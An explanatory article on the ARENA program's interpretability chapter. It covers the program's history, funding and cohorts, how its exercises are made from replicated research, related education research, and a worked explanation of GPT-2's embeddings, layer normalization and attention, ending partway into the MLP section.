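# The ARENA interpretability chapter: how its exercises teach transformer internals

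## What ARENA is and where its interpretability chapter came from

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a training program in technical AI safety, the research and engineering work of keeping AI systems from behaving in ways their developers did not intend. Its curriculum is a series of programming exercises that anyone can work through online for free. Two or three times a year, up to about 30 people come to London to spend four or five weeks working full time on a selection of these exercises, mostly in pairs.

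One chapter of the curriculum covers interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Learners first write a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, and then repeat published experiments on how transformers work internally. In exit surveys from the first two bootcamps of 2026, this chapter was participants' most common choice for favorite part of the curriculum.

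### What mechanistic interpretability tries to do

A neural network is essentially a very long list of numbers. Programmers choose how the numbers combine, but a training process sets their values, adjusting them repeatedly until the network gets good at its task. For a language model, the task is to predict the next piece of text. The trained network works, often surprisingly well, but nobody can tell how it works by looking at the numbers.

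Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers treat the network roughly as an engineer treats a compiled program without the source code. They look for the intermediate steps, work out which parts of the network perform them, and test their explanation by altering a part and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. Other interpretability research has less ambitious goals, such as building models simple enough to read directly, like small decision trees, or estimating which inputs or training examples influenced a particular decision.

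Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that ARENA's learners rebuild, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token.

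Newcomers easily confuse weights with activations. Weights are the values the model learned in training, about 124 million of them in the smallest GPT-2, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the values the model computes as it turns a particular prompt into an output, so they differ between prompts. Weights are roughly like a program's code, and activations are roughly like the contents of its variables while it runs.

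After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A formula known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability of coming next is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary holds only three tokens, and that after "The Eiffel Tower is in" the model gives logits of 5 to "Paris", 3 to "France" and 1 to "Rome". The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely.

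This is why interpretability researchers often measure differences between logits. To test whether part of a model favors "Paris" over "Rome", they can overwrite that part's activations and measure how much the difference between the two logits changes. Several of ARENA's exercises build on this experiment.

Researchers have become more modest about how much such experiments can explain. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains for lay readers that attempts to use detailed maps of model internals for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods, and that researchers stopped hoping for one technique that would explain everything. ARENA's chapter has changed similarly and now teaches a mix of tools.

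### Who runs it and who pays

Callum McDougall founded ARENA. According to his forum profile, he spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. He taught throughout the early bootcamps and ran the second with Kathryn O'Rourke. A new team ran the fourth, in 2024: Chloe Li led the program and designed curriculum along with James Hindmarch, Gracie Green handled operations, and James Fox was director. By the eighth, in mid-2026, Hindmarch was program lead, Joly Scriven ran operations, David Quarel was head teaching assistant, and Fox was an adviser. McDougall took turns as a teaching assistant on that run. He had also written a large batch of new exercises, released in February 2026, but said at the time that he would not work on more in the short to medium term.

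The grants on public record come from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The first was $18,800 in February 2023, and two larger grants followed that May. One was $146,165 to the charity AI Safety Support for ARENA, listed in *AI Safety Support* (2023) by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving. For the other, Open Philanthropy recommended $223,569 for Conjecture, a London AI company that was to host the program.

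From then on the money went to ARENA directly. Open Philanthropy recommended £100,000 (about $127,350) in November 2023 and £245,895 (about $318,272) in July 2024. The largest grant dates from January 2025. Open Philanthropy first announced it as £817,200, but after a revision in May 2025, Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists it as £845,790 (about $1,037,061). The six grants add up to roughly $1.87 million. ARENA also thanked Coefficient Giving for its support in its reports on the seventh and eighth runs.

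Participants do not pay to attend, but the support they receive has varied. For the second run, ARENA planned stipends of around $3,000 to $4,500 per person, from which participants would pay for their own housing. That run was expensive. The next one offered £500 toward travel and £1,000 toward housing instead of a stipend (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023, *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*). By the ninth run, ARENA covered travel, visas, accommodation and meals in full, still without a stipend.

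The bootcamp's first run had five full-time participants. The cohort grew from 11 people in the third run to 33 in the fourth. The fifth had 28 and the sixth had 27, by ARENA's count, and the seventh, which ARENA held at the start of 2026, had 29. The second run was planned for a WeWork office in Moorgate, alongside MATS, a mentorship program for new AI safety researchers. Since the third run, ARENA has been based at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in Shoreditch that also houses safety organizations such as Apollo Research.

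| Run | Dates | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA 1.0 | around autumn 2022 | 5 full-time |
| ARENA 2.0 | May 22 – June 30, 2023 | 15–25 planned |
| ARENA 3.0 | January 8 – February 2, 2024 (as announced) | 11 |
| ARENA 4.0 | September 2 – October 4, 2024 | 33 |
| ARENA 5.0 | April 28 – May 30, 2025 (as announced) | 28 |
| ARENA 6.0 | September 1 – October 3, 2025 | 27 |
| ARENA 7.0 | January 5 – February 6, 2026 | 29 |
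| ARENA 8.0 | May 25 – June 26, 2026 | 26 |
| ARENA 9.0 | October 5 – November 6, 2026 (as announced) | about 30 expected |

### Where the material came from

McDougall combined two existing courses with lessons from the first run to make the curriculum for the second. The interpretability chapter also drew on work by the researcher Neel Nanda.

ARENA's most direct ancestor is the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) from Redwood Research, an AI safety lab in Berkeley, California. McDougall attended the second MLAB, then quit his job to work on alignment full time. ARENA took its format from MLAB, with participants learning machine learning by coding it in pairs under time pressure. Most of ARENA's opening chapter, on the fundamentals of neural networks, is also based on MLAB's exercises.

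A 2023 exchange under ARENA's call for applicants gives a sense of how much ARENA took from MLAB. An applicant who had already taken a winter offshoot of MLAB asked where to join. They were told that the first week of the older course "maps quite closely onto the first week of ARENA", apart from some additions on tools and debugging, and that they might start partway through the second week. The applicant had also found the offshoot's interpretability material unpolished, and said it left out two topics that ARENA covered. This is one person's impression of one edition, but it fits the other evidence that MLAB supplied the foundations and the interpretability exercises came largely from elsewhere.

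Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum, a set of readings and exercises for self-study, is the other course ARENA draws on. Its contribution is harder to identify because ARENA credits it as a basis for the whole program without linking it to particular exercises.

The most important person for the interpretability chapter is Nanda, who now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. He created TransformerLens, a software library for reading and editing the activations of GPT-style language models. Without such a tool, a beginner would spend much of the week extracting intermediate values from code that wasn't designed to expose them. Several of the chapter's exercise sets also started from tutorial notebooks that Nanda published. The exercises on indirect object identification, a much-studied task in which a model has to finish a sentence with the right one of two names, began as his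 demonstration of how to explore an unfamiliar model. Another of his notebooks became the last part of the original exercises on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into simpler pieces. Nanda soon borrowed from McDougall in turn, building the practical steps of his advice for people entering the field around McDougall's tutorials.

McDougall also used material that didn't come through Nanda. He started his exercises on superposition (the way a model can store more features than it has dimensions) from a notebook that Anthropic's researchers had released with their work on the topic.

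### The chapter and its neighbors

ARENA's chapter 0 covers the fundamentals of neural networks, chapter 1 covers transformers and interpretability, and chapter 2 covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Chapter 3 covers evaluations, which test what a language model can do and tends to do. Chapter 4, added in early 2026, covers alignment science, and learners build and examine cases of models behaving badly.

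In 2023 interpretability took up nine working days of a six-week program, and chapter 3 originally taught the engineering of large training runs. Participants rated that engineering chapter less highly, and the organizers came to think that interpretability was crowding out other kinds of safety research. For the third run, McDougall and O'Rourke cut the program to four weeks and removed the engineering chapter. They also cut interpretability to five days but added methods for changing a model's behavior from the inside. As a result, the bootcamp has since had more interpretability exercises than anyone could finish in the allotted week. The fourth run, which lasted five weeks, was the first to include the evaluations week.

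McDougall described the current layout in *New ARENA material* (2026), the post in which he released the alignment science chapter. An exercise set is one notebook on one topic, and he reckons on a day or two of work for each of the new ones. The main sets in the interpretability chapter are these, with section numbers where his post gives them:

- Transformers from Scratch (1.1): building a GPT-2-style model, training it and generating text with it.
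- Intro to Mech Interp (1.2): using TransformerLens, and finding induction heads, components that look for an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it.
- Linear Probes (1.3.1): training simple classifiers on activations to read out a property, such as whether a statement is true.
- Function vectors and steering: extracting vectors from a model's activations and adding them back in elsewhere to change what it does.
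- Superposition: watching very small models squeeze many features into few dimensions.
- Sparse autoencoders (1.3.3): training a second network to rewrite activations as a few active units out of many.
- Activation Oracles (1.3.4): using a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.
- Indirect object identification: tracing the components that GPT-2 uses to pick the right name.
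- Attribution Graphs (1.4.2): mapping how the units of sparse autoencoders and similar networks affect one another on a single prompt.

McDougall recommends Transformers from Scratch as preparation for all the new sets, and Intro to Mech Interp for some of them. Otherwise, learners can take the new sets in any order.

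## How an exercise set is made and what a learner does with it

Most sets in the chapter reproduce published research, so whoever writes one has to redo that research first. McDougall has described doing this for three sets: indirect object identification, superposition and sparse autoencoders, and function vectors. Each time he started from existing code or a paper, replicated the main results until he understood them, and turned his own notebook into exercises.

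### Choosing a topic

McDougall wants an exercise set to cover a topic that researchers are still working on, except in the parts of the curriculum that only lay groundwork. He also wants it to teach both some theory and some coding skills, and he considers the function vectors set a perfect example. Learners extract a vector while a model performs a simple task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and use it to make the model perform that task on another prompt. They also learn to use nnsight, a software library similar in purpose to TransformerLens. McDougall wants the exercises to need little computing power, though he noted that libraries like nnsight were making this less of a constraint.

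McDougall applied these criteria when he decided to leave out causal tracing, a method for finding where a model processes a fact. Researchers corrupt the input, then restore activations a few at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. McDougall agreed that the ideas behind the method had been influential, but he saw little current research on it. He also thought students would find it unsatisfying to code, since the work is mostly careful implementation of an exact algorithm and involves few ideas. And he had no convenient model to run it on. The obvious candidate was a small model that classifies strings of brackets, which Redwood Research had studied, but Redwood's write-up was very long and depended on quirks of that model.

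Two of these objections are about how well the method would work as an exercise and have little bearing on its value to researchers. Much of experimental work consists of carefully following an exact procedure, and a curriculum whose exercises are chosen partly because they are satisfying will tend to include less of it.

### From a paper to a notebook

McDougall advises starting from existing material, ideally a self-contained notebook whose output is easy to see, rather than an empty file. For the exercises on indirect object identification and superposition, he had notebooks by Nanda and by Anthropic's researchers. For function vectors, he had only a demonstration of nnsight's basic syntax, so he worked through the paper section by section, with some of its authors available to answer questions.

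The second step is replication, which he keeps as easy as he can. If someone has published usable code, he takes it. Whenever he has to work something out, he writes an explanation to himself between the blocks of code, often in shorthand. He puts nearly all the code into heavily commented functions, leaving only about one to four lines outside them in each block. These habits help because he later turns the same notebook into the exercises. His notes become explanations for students, and each self-contained function is a candidate for an exercise. In all three cases he did most of the replication in one intense weekend.

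The code he had to write varied by exercise set. For indirect object identification, most of it was for path patching, which tests how much one part of a model affects another along a chosen route. He wrote many variants, then combined them into one function that could reproduce one of the paper's main results. For sparse autoencoders, he built a tool to animate the training of small networks, which also let him see whether his code for resetting useless units worked.

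In the third step he rereads the notebook as a student would. He was recently in roughly the student's position, so he can answer most questions about the exercises by looking back at his own replication. Each section should teach students whatever he needed to know to get through it. To divide the work, he lists the ideas he needed for each piece of code and tries to write exercises that test one idea at a time. If he got stuck somewhere, he will probably add a hint there.

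Path patching is a good example of this. Some of his variants had become complicated, so he looked for the simplest case, where the path runs from one component directly to the final value of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. That case became the first exercise, and it introduces students to the general idea.

Anthropic's superposition notebook calculated the dimensionality of each feature, roughly how much of a dimension the feature has to itself, inside a function that drew a plot. Someone could run the notebook and see the plot without noticing the calculation. McDougall thought the concept was worth understanding, so in ARENA's superposition set he moved the calculation into a separate function and made writing it an exercise.

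McDougall added an exercise to the function vectors set because of a point that had confused him. In his first version, students extracted a vector during one forward pass (a single run of the model on an input) and inserted it during a second. He later realized that nnsight could do both in one pass, and drew a diagram to work out the difference. In the added exercise, students who have done the two steps separately adapt their code to do them together. The notebook includes a tidier version of his diagram.

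McDougall made the earliest, cruder superposition exercises by removing a few lines from each of several blocks of Anthropic's code. This is the quickest way to make an exercise, but a student can often guess a missing line from the code around it. The dimensionality exercise is better because McDougall chose which code to leave out based on the idea it contains.

The method's weakness is that it uses the writer's difficulties to predict the student's. McDougall had heard a talk on indirect object identification and explained it to participants at another bootcamp before he wrote his exercises on it. Someone with that background gets stuck in different places from a newcomer. Students partly correct for this by reporting bugs and suggesting changes in ARENA's Slack group.

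### One exercise from the learner's side

A notebook section opens with its learning objectives, usually three to six bullet points, followed by an explanation of the topic and then the exercises. In *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*, the late 2023 post that released the first version of the exercises on those topics, McDougall told readers to fill in functions according to a specification, run the supplied tests, and look at the solutions when stuck.

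The example below is a small exercise on the causal mask, a part of every GPT-style model. It follows ARENA's format but is not from ARENA.

An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. For each position $q$, it computes a score $s_{qk}$ for how much to draw on each position $k$, and a softmax turns the scores for $q$ into weights that add up to 1. The model learns by predicting the next token, so it must not be able to look ahead. Programmers prevent this by replacing the scores of all later positions with minus infinity:

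$$\tilde{s}_{qk} = \begin{cases} s_{qk} & \text{if } k \le q \\ -\infty & \text{if } k > q \end{cases}$$

Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, the softmax then gives later positions no weight at all. After this explanation, the learner finds an unfinished function:

```python
def apply_causal_mask(scores: torch.Tensor) -> torch.Tensor:
    """
    Stop each position from attending to later positions.

    scores: shape (seq, seq). scores[q, k] is the score that
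        position q gives to position k, before the softmax.
    Returns a tensor of the same shape, with minus infinity
        wherever k is greater than q.
    """
    raise NotImplementedError()
```

The first line is the signature, which gives the function's name and the types of its input and output. The text between the triple quotes is the docstring, the specification the learner has to meet. The last line is a placeholder for the missing body. A hint might point to `triu`, a function in the PyTorch library that keeps the upper-right triangle of a matrix and sets the rest to zero, and ask which diagonal the triangle should start from. The solution takes three lines:

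```python
    seq = scores.shape[-1]
    later = torch.ones(seq, seq).triu(diagonal=1).bool()
    return scores.masked_fill(later, float("-inf"))
```

The test function runs the learner's code on a small input with a known answer:

```python
def test_apply_causal_mask(fn):
    inf = float("inf")
    scores = torch.tensor([[1., 2., 3.],
                           [4., 5., 6.],
                           [7., 8., 9.]])
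    expected = torch.tensor([[1., -inf, -inf],
                             [4., 5., -inf],
                             [7., 8., 9.]])
    result = fn(scores)
    assert result.shape == scores.shape, "Wrong shape"
    torch.testing.assert_close(result, expected)
```

An easy mistake is to leave out `diagonal=1`. By default, `triu` includes the main diagonal, so the mask also hides every token from itself. The code runs without an error and the output has the right shape, but three of the nine values are wrong and the test fails. The first row is all minus infinity, so its softmax would divide zero by zero.

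Filling in 0 instead of minus infinity is a more dangerous mistake, because $e^0$ is 1. The first row of scores becomes 1, 0 and 0, and the softmax gives weights of about 58%, 21% and 21%, so the first position takes 42% of its information from tokens it should not see. The code still runs, and a model trained with this bug would score very well at predicting the next token, because it could partly read the answer. The test catches this mistake too, in about a second, while a learner working alone might spend an afternoon finding it.

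Learners who get stuck can consult the solution. By October 2024 the exercises on sparse autoencoders had separate exercise and solution notebooks, and the solution notebook showed the expected output as well as the code. Exercises also have ratings for difficulty and importance. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, written by a former participant, describes the importance ratings as useful for deciding what to skip, but recommends mostly ignoring the difficulty ratings, since some hard exercises are also essential. For important exercises, it suggests that learners work out which piece of information they are missing, take only that from the solution, and finish the rest alone.

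McDougall likes a section to end with a result, such as a plot or text from a language model. After the mask exercise, a learner might plot a real attention head's weights and see that the upper-right half of the grid is empty.

### What a passing test shows

The test above checks the shape of the output and compares its values with an answer worked out by hand. Shape matters because much of the code in a transformer rearranges large grids of numbers, and it is easy to swap a grid's rows and columns by mistake. For larger functions, working out the answer by hand is tedious, so course designers compare the learner's output with that of trusted code. In *CSED503 HW4*, a University of Washington homework assignment on attention, students fill in a scaffold that divides the calculation into small steps, then check their version against PyTorch's built-in one.

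Comparing an answer with a reference works best when a question has only one right answer, but questions about a model's weights often have many. Anthropic's researchers published pen-and-paper exercises on their Transformer Circuits Thread. Readers write out the weights of attention heads that perform given tasks, such as finding tokens similar to the current one. The exercises have worked answers but no tests, and the answers include notes that other solutions are equally correct.

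The algebra is short. Two weight matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine where a head looks, and they affect the scores only through the product $W_Q^T W_K$. If $R$ is any rotation, then $R^T R$ is the identity matrix, so

$$(R W_Q)^T (R W_K) = W_Q^T R^T R W_K = W_Q^T W_K$$

Rotating both matrices changes every number in them but not the head's behavior, so a test that compared weights with a reference answer would fail a correct solution. The test would have to compare the two heads' behavior instead. This may be one reason fill-in exercises mostly ask for functions, whose outputs are easy to compare.

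A test can also miss faults outside the cases it covers. Suppose a learner ends the mask function with `masked_fill_`, which edits the original tensor instead of making a new one. The test passes because the returned values are right, but the function has also overwritten the scores it received. If the learner later plots the unmasked scores, the plot will be wrong.

The larger gap is in research judgment. An exercise might have the learner write a function that switches off one attention head and measures the change in the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The learner writes it correctly, passes the test, finds that the difference drops from 4 to 1, and concludes that this head stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. But the head might only carry the information from one token position to another. Or setting its output to zero might have pushed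 later layers into a state they never met in training, so that much of the drop is damage unrelated to Paris. The learner would need further experiments to check either possibility, because the test function only checks the subtraction.

Completing an exercise also doesn't show whether the learner would have thought of the experiment, because whoever wrote it has already chosen the prompt, the component and the measurement. Those choices are often the hard part of research. McDougall has tried to address this in some of the newer material. In one exercise in the alignment science chapter, learners start with a failed attempt to steer a model's behavior and have to find out what went wrong inside the model.

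Tests can overstate how well people understand their own code. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), students submitted programs and then took an oral exam given by an AI system. On one exercise, 99.4% of submissions scored 90 or above on the automatic tests, while the same students' oral scores ranged from 15 to 93. The paper also cites a finding from before generative AI that about a third of introductory students whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain them. When almost everyone passes a test, passing is weak evidence of any one person's understanding. These results come from specific tests and exercises, though, and harder tests might have separated the students better.

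This matters less in ARENA, where learners run the tests for their own benefit and the main value of a test is speed. In *Beyond Simple Input-Output Assessment Tasks* (2026), students in machine learning and operating systems courses preferred automatic grading to human grading overall, though opinions varied, and the study attributes this preference to fast feedback. But according to *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025), several literature reviews found too little evidence that automatic feedback improves learning in programming courses, and the few studies with positive results had limitations.

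### What education research says about filling in code

The studies below tested teaching methods similar to ARENA's, but not ARENA itself. Education researchers have names for most of these methods. A worked example is a problem with its full solution. In a completion problem, the learner gets part of a solution and supplies the rest. With fading, the teacher gives less of the solution as the learner improves. ARENA's solution notebooks are worked examples, and its exercises are completion problems with rather large gaps.

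In *Strategies for Programming Instruction in High School*, van Merriënboer (1990) compared two matched groups, 57 students in total, who took a ten-lesson programming course. The completion group modified and extended existing programs, while the other group designed and coded new ones. Afterward, the completion group was better at constructing programs, and fewer of its members had dropped out, but the two groups were equally good at interpreting programs. The completion students made better use of templates (standard patterns of code) without necessarily understanding how they worked.

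That last result should worry anyone who teaches interpretability this way, because a learner may get good at standard steps such as caching activations, looping over heads and plotting a grid, but have only a vague idea of what the grid means.

In a shorter experiment, van Merriënboer and de Croock (1992, *Strategies for computer-based programming instruction*) taught 40 undergraduates with no programming experience to write simple drawing programs in two and a half hours. The completion group again used templates better, both when writing programs and on a multiple-choice test. They suggest completion helps because students cannot finish a partial program without studying it carefully, whereas students who write from scratch keep stopping to look for examples.

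This explanation fits some ARENA exercises better than others. A learner can finish the causal mask function by reading only its docstring. The function vectors exercise asks students to adapt their own working code to do two steps in one pass. This is much closer to what van Merriënboer and de Croock had in mind, because students have to read the code to adapt it.

Some researchers have gone further and replaced typing with Parsons problems, in which the learner puts the scrambled lines of a correct program in order. Earlier research cited in *Understanding the Effects of Using Parsons Problems to Scaffold Code Writing* (2023) found that students could learn as much this way as by writing the same code, and in less time. Faded Parsons problems also leave parts of the lines blank. Participants in *Learning to Program != "One-Size-Fits-All"* (2025) said that these problems made coding easier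 and prompted them to think more deeply, though two complained that dragging the blocks slowed them down. On this evidence, learners may not need to type out a whole function to learn what it does.

There is much more evidence on worked examples, but it comes from mathematics. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 studies, from elementary school to university. Worked examples raised performance by an average of 0.48 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who had worked examples would do better than about 68% of those who did not.

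ARENA could ask learners to explain each step, to help those who pass tests without understanding, but in that meta-analysis worked examples helped less in studies that added such prompts. Correct examples also helped more than incorrect ones, whether the incorrect ones were used alone or mixed with correct ones, which seems to count against exercises built around failed experiments. But these studies measured mathematics performance. An exercise on a failed steering attempt aims to make learners more suspicious of their own results, which a mathematics test would probably not measure.

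The best amount of support also depends on what the learner already knows. Renkl and Atkinson, in *Structuring the Transition From Example Study to Problem Solving*, conclude from earlier research that worked examples are very effective when people start learning a skill, and that solving problems works better later on. They recommend gradually demanding more of learners as the material becomes less of a strain. Most of the programming studies above used beginners, while ARENA's learners can already program. They are often new to the ideas in a notebook, so they could plausibly need a lot of help with the ideas and little with the code.

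It may also help to remove support only as learners succeed. In an experiment on electrical circuit analysis, high school students who took on additional steps only after getting the previous ones right remembered more and could apply more to new problems than students whose support shrank on a fixed schedule, and they needed no more time. A notebook removes support on a fixed schedule, since its gaps are the same for everybody. Hints and solutions make it more flexible, but learners must judge how much help they need, and those who are struggling don't always judge this well.

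ARENA's notebooks do give less support in places. The late-2023 superposition material had six guided parts and a seventh on double descent, in which a model's errors fall, rise and fall again as it gets more data or more parameters. The seventh part had a single open-ended exercise, which was to replicate an Anthropic paper with plenty of guidance. This exercise came closest to independent research, but it was also one of the easiest to miss. By October 2024 it had become bonus material, and McDougall was steering most people toward a newer notebook that left it out. The former participant who wrote the guide to solo study typically skipped bonus sections for lack of time and thought that most others in the cohort did too.

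## Building a transformer from scratch

Most of the chapter's later exercises read or change a value inside a transformer, such as a score in an attention head or the residual stream after the sixth layer. Learners who have written the model themselves know where these values come from and what shape they have. This is probably the main reason McDougall recommends the set as preparation for all his newer ones. According to *New ARENA material*, earlier versions of ARENA advised against AI coding assistants because working through the exact matrix products in attention by hand gives people a mechanical understanding of it. McDougall thinks some of this still holds, but he now leans toward recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster.

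BlueDot's *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a course unit that follows ARENA's chapter, has this set and the introduction to TransformerLens as its core and lists six other sets as optional. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, suggests aiming for the same two sets first. Kaieda could read the mathematics but kept getting stuck on the shapes of tensors, the multidimensional arrays of numbers that the code works on. Another learner, LP, expanded personal notes on ARENA's set into *Understand Transformers through Tensor Shapes*, an annotated GPT-2 that gives the tensor shape at every step.

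The model doesn't take much code. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) specifies a GPT, including training and text generation, in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode.

Each of the 12 layers in the smallest GPT-2 has 12 attention heads of size 64 and an MLP (a small two-step network) with a width of 3,072. For a text of $n$ tokens, up to a maximum of 1,024, the residual stream is an $n \times 768$ grid with one row per token. Code usually processes several texts at once, which adds a batch axis at the front, but formulas tend to omit it. With tokens as rows, weight matrices go on the right of the vectors, as in LP's code. Many papers use columns for tokens instead, which reverses the order of multiplication.

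### Embeddings and layer normalization

The first step is a lookup. The token embedding $W_E$ is a $50{,}257 \times 768$ table with a row for each token in the vocabulary, and the position embedding $W_{pos}$ is a $1{,}024 \times 768$ table with a row for each place in the text. The model adds the two rows:

$$x_t = W_E[\text{token}_t] + W_{pos}[t]$$

The result for the whole text is an $n \times 768$ matrix. Without the position rows, a single attention layer would treat the tokens before any given position as an unordered collection. GPT-2 learns its position table during training, and the table has only 1,024 rows. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used fixed sine and cosine waves instead, partly because they might let the model handle texts longer than those in training. A learned table gave nearly identical results.

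Before each attention or MLP layer, the model normalizes a copy of the residual stream, one token at a time:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the token's 768 numbers, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The model learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$, each with 768 entries, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The output keeps the shape $n \times 768$. For a token with only the four numbers 2, 4, 4 and 6, the mean is 4 and the variance is 2, so normalization gives about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41 before the scale and shift.

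GPT-2's placement of normalization is now dated. The original transformer normalized after adding a layer's output to the residual stream. For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues moved this step to the layer's input and added one more normalization at the end of the model (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) describes two newer arrangements as standard, including one that normalizes each layer's output. Learners who go on to a recent model will find the same parts in a slightly different order.

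### Attention

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each head has its own weights and starts by multiplying the normalized stream $\tilde{X}$ by three matrices, each $768 \times 64$:

$$Q = \tilde{X} W_Q + b_Q, \qquad K = \tilde{X} W_K + b_K, \qquad V = \tilde{X} W_V + b_V$$

All three results are $n \times 64$. The rows of $Q$ are queries, the rows of $K$ are keys and the rows of $V$ are values. Roughly, a position's query encodes what kind of token is relevant to it, its key encodes what kind of token it holds, and its value is the content that the head can copy elsewhere. The head compares every query with every key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

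$$S = \frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

$S$ is an $n \times n$ grid of scores. Since $d_{head}$ is 64, GPT-2 divides by 8. The causal mask then replaces the scores for later positions with minus infinity, and a softmax over each row turns the rest into weights $A$, also $n \times n$. The last two steps average the values with these weights and convert the result back to the width of the residual stream:

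$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{mask}(S)), \qquad Z = AV, \qquad \text{output} = Z W_O$$

$Z$ is $n \times 64$ and the output matrix $W_O$ is $64 \times 768$, so the head's output is $n \times 768$ and can be added to the stream. The layer also adds one bias vector, $b_O$.

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ to keep the softmax's slopes from becoming too small. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product is a sum of $d_{head} = 64$ terms that each have variance 1, so it has a variance of 64 and a standard deviation of 8. If a position can attend to only two tokens and their scores differ by 8, the softmax gives the higher-scoring token 99.97% of the weight. If $p$ is that weight, its slope with respect to the token's score is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.0003. Training uses such slopes to adjust the model,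 so this head would barely learn. After dividing by 8, the scores differ by 1, the weight is 73% and the slope is about 0.2, almost 600 times as large.

Vaswani and colleagues describe the last step differently. They place the outputs of all the heads side by side, which in GPT-2 gives $12 \times 64 = 768$ numbers per token, and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same answer as a sum:

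$$[Z^1, \dots, Z^{12}] \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 \\ \vdots \\ W_O^{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} Z^h W_O^h$$

Using one large matrix is faster, but writing the output as a sum over heads is more useful for interpretability because it shows that each head makes a separate contribution. A researcher can measure or remove that contribution without changing the other heads in that layer.

### A three-token example

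Take a single head of size 4 in a model of width 4, ignore the biases, and suppose that the first three matrices have already produced these rows for a three-token text:

$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 & 1 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix} \quad K = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \quad V = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

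The dot product of the third query and the first key is $3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4$. Doing this for every pair, then dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$, gives

$$QK^T = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 & 4 \\ 2 & 2 & 4 \\ 4 & 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad S = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The mask removes the three scores above the diagonal, and the softmax works along each row:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.67 & 0.24 & 0.09 \end{bmatrix}$$

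The mask lets the first token attend only to itself. Without the mask, the second token would give 58% of its attention to the third. For the third token, the exponentials of the scaled scores 2, 1 and 0 are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the last row: 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the learner forgot to divide the scores by 2, that row would be 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, with much more of the weight on the first token.

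The third token's weighted sum of values is

$$0.67\,(1, 0, 2, 0) + 0.24\,(0, 1, 2, 0) + 0.09\,(1, 1, 0, 0) \approx (0.76,\ 0.33,\ 1.82,\ 0)$$

Finally, suppose $W_O$ swaps the first two entries, halves the third, and moves that halved value to fourth place. The head's output is then about (0.33, 0.76, 0, 0.91). If the residual stream at that position held (1, 1, 1, 1), adding the output would give (1.33, 1.76, 1, 1.91).

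### The MLP layer, the residual stream and the unembedding

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, bends them with a nonlinear function, and compresses them again:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \mathrm{GELU}(x W_{in} + b_{in})\, W_{out} + b_{out}$$

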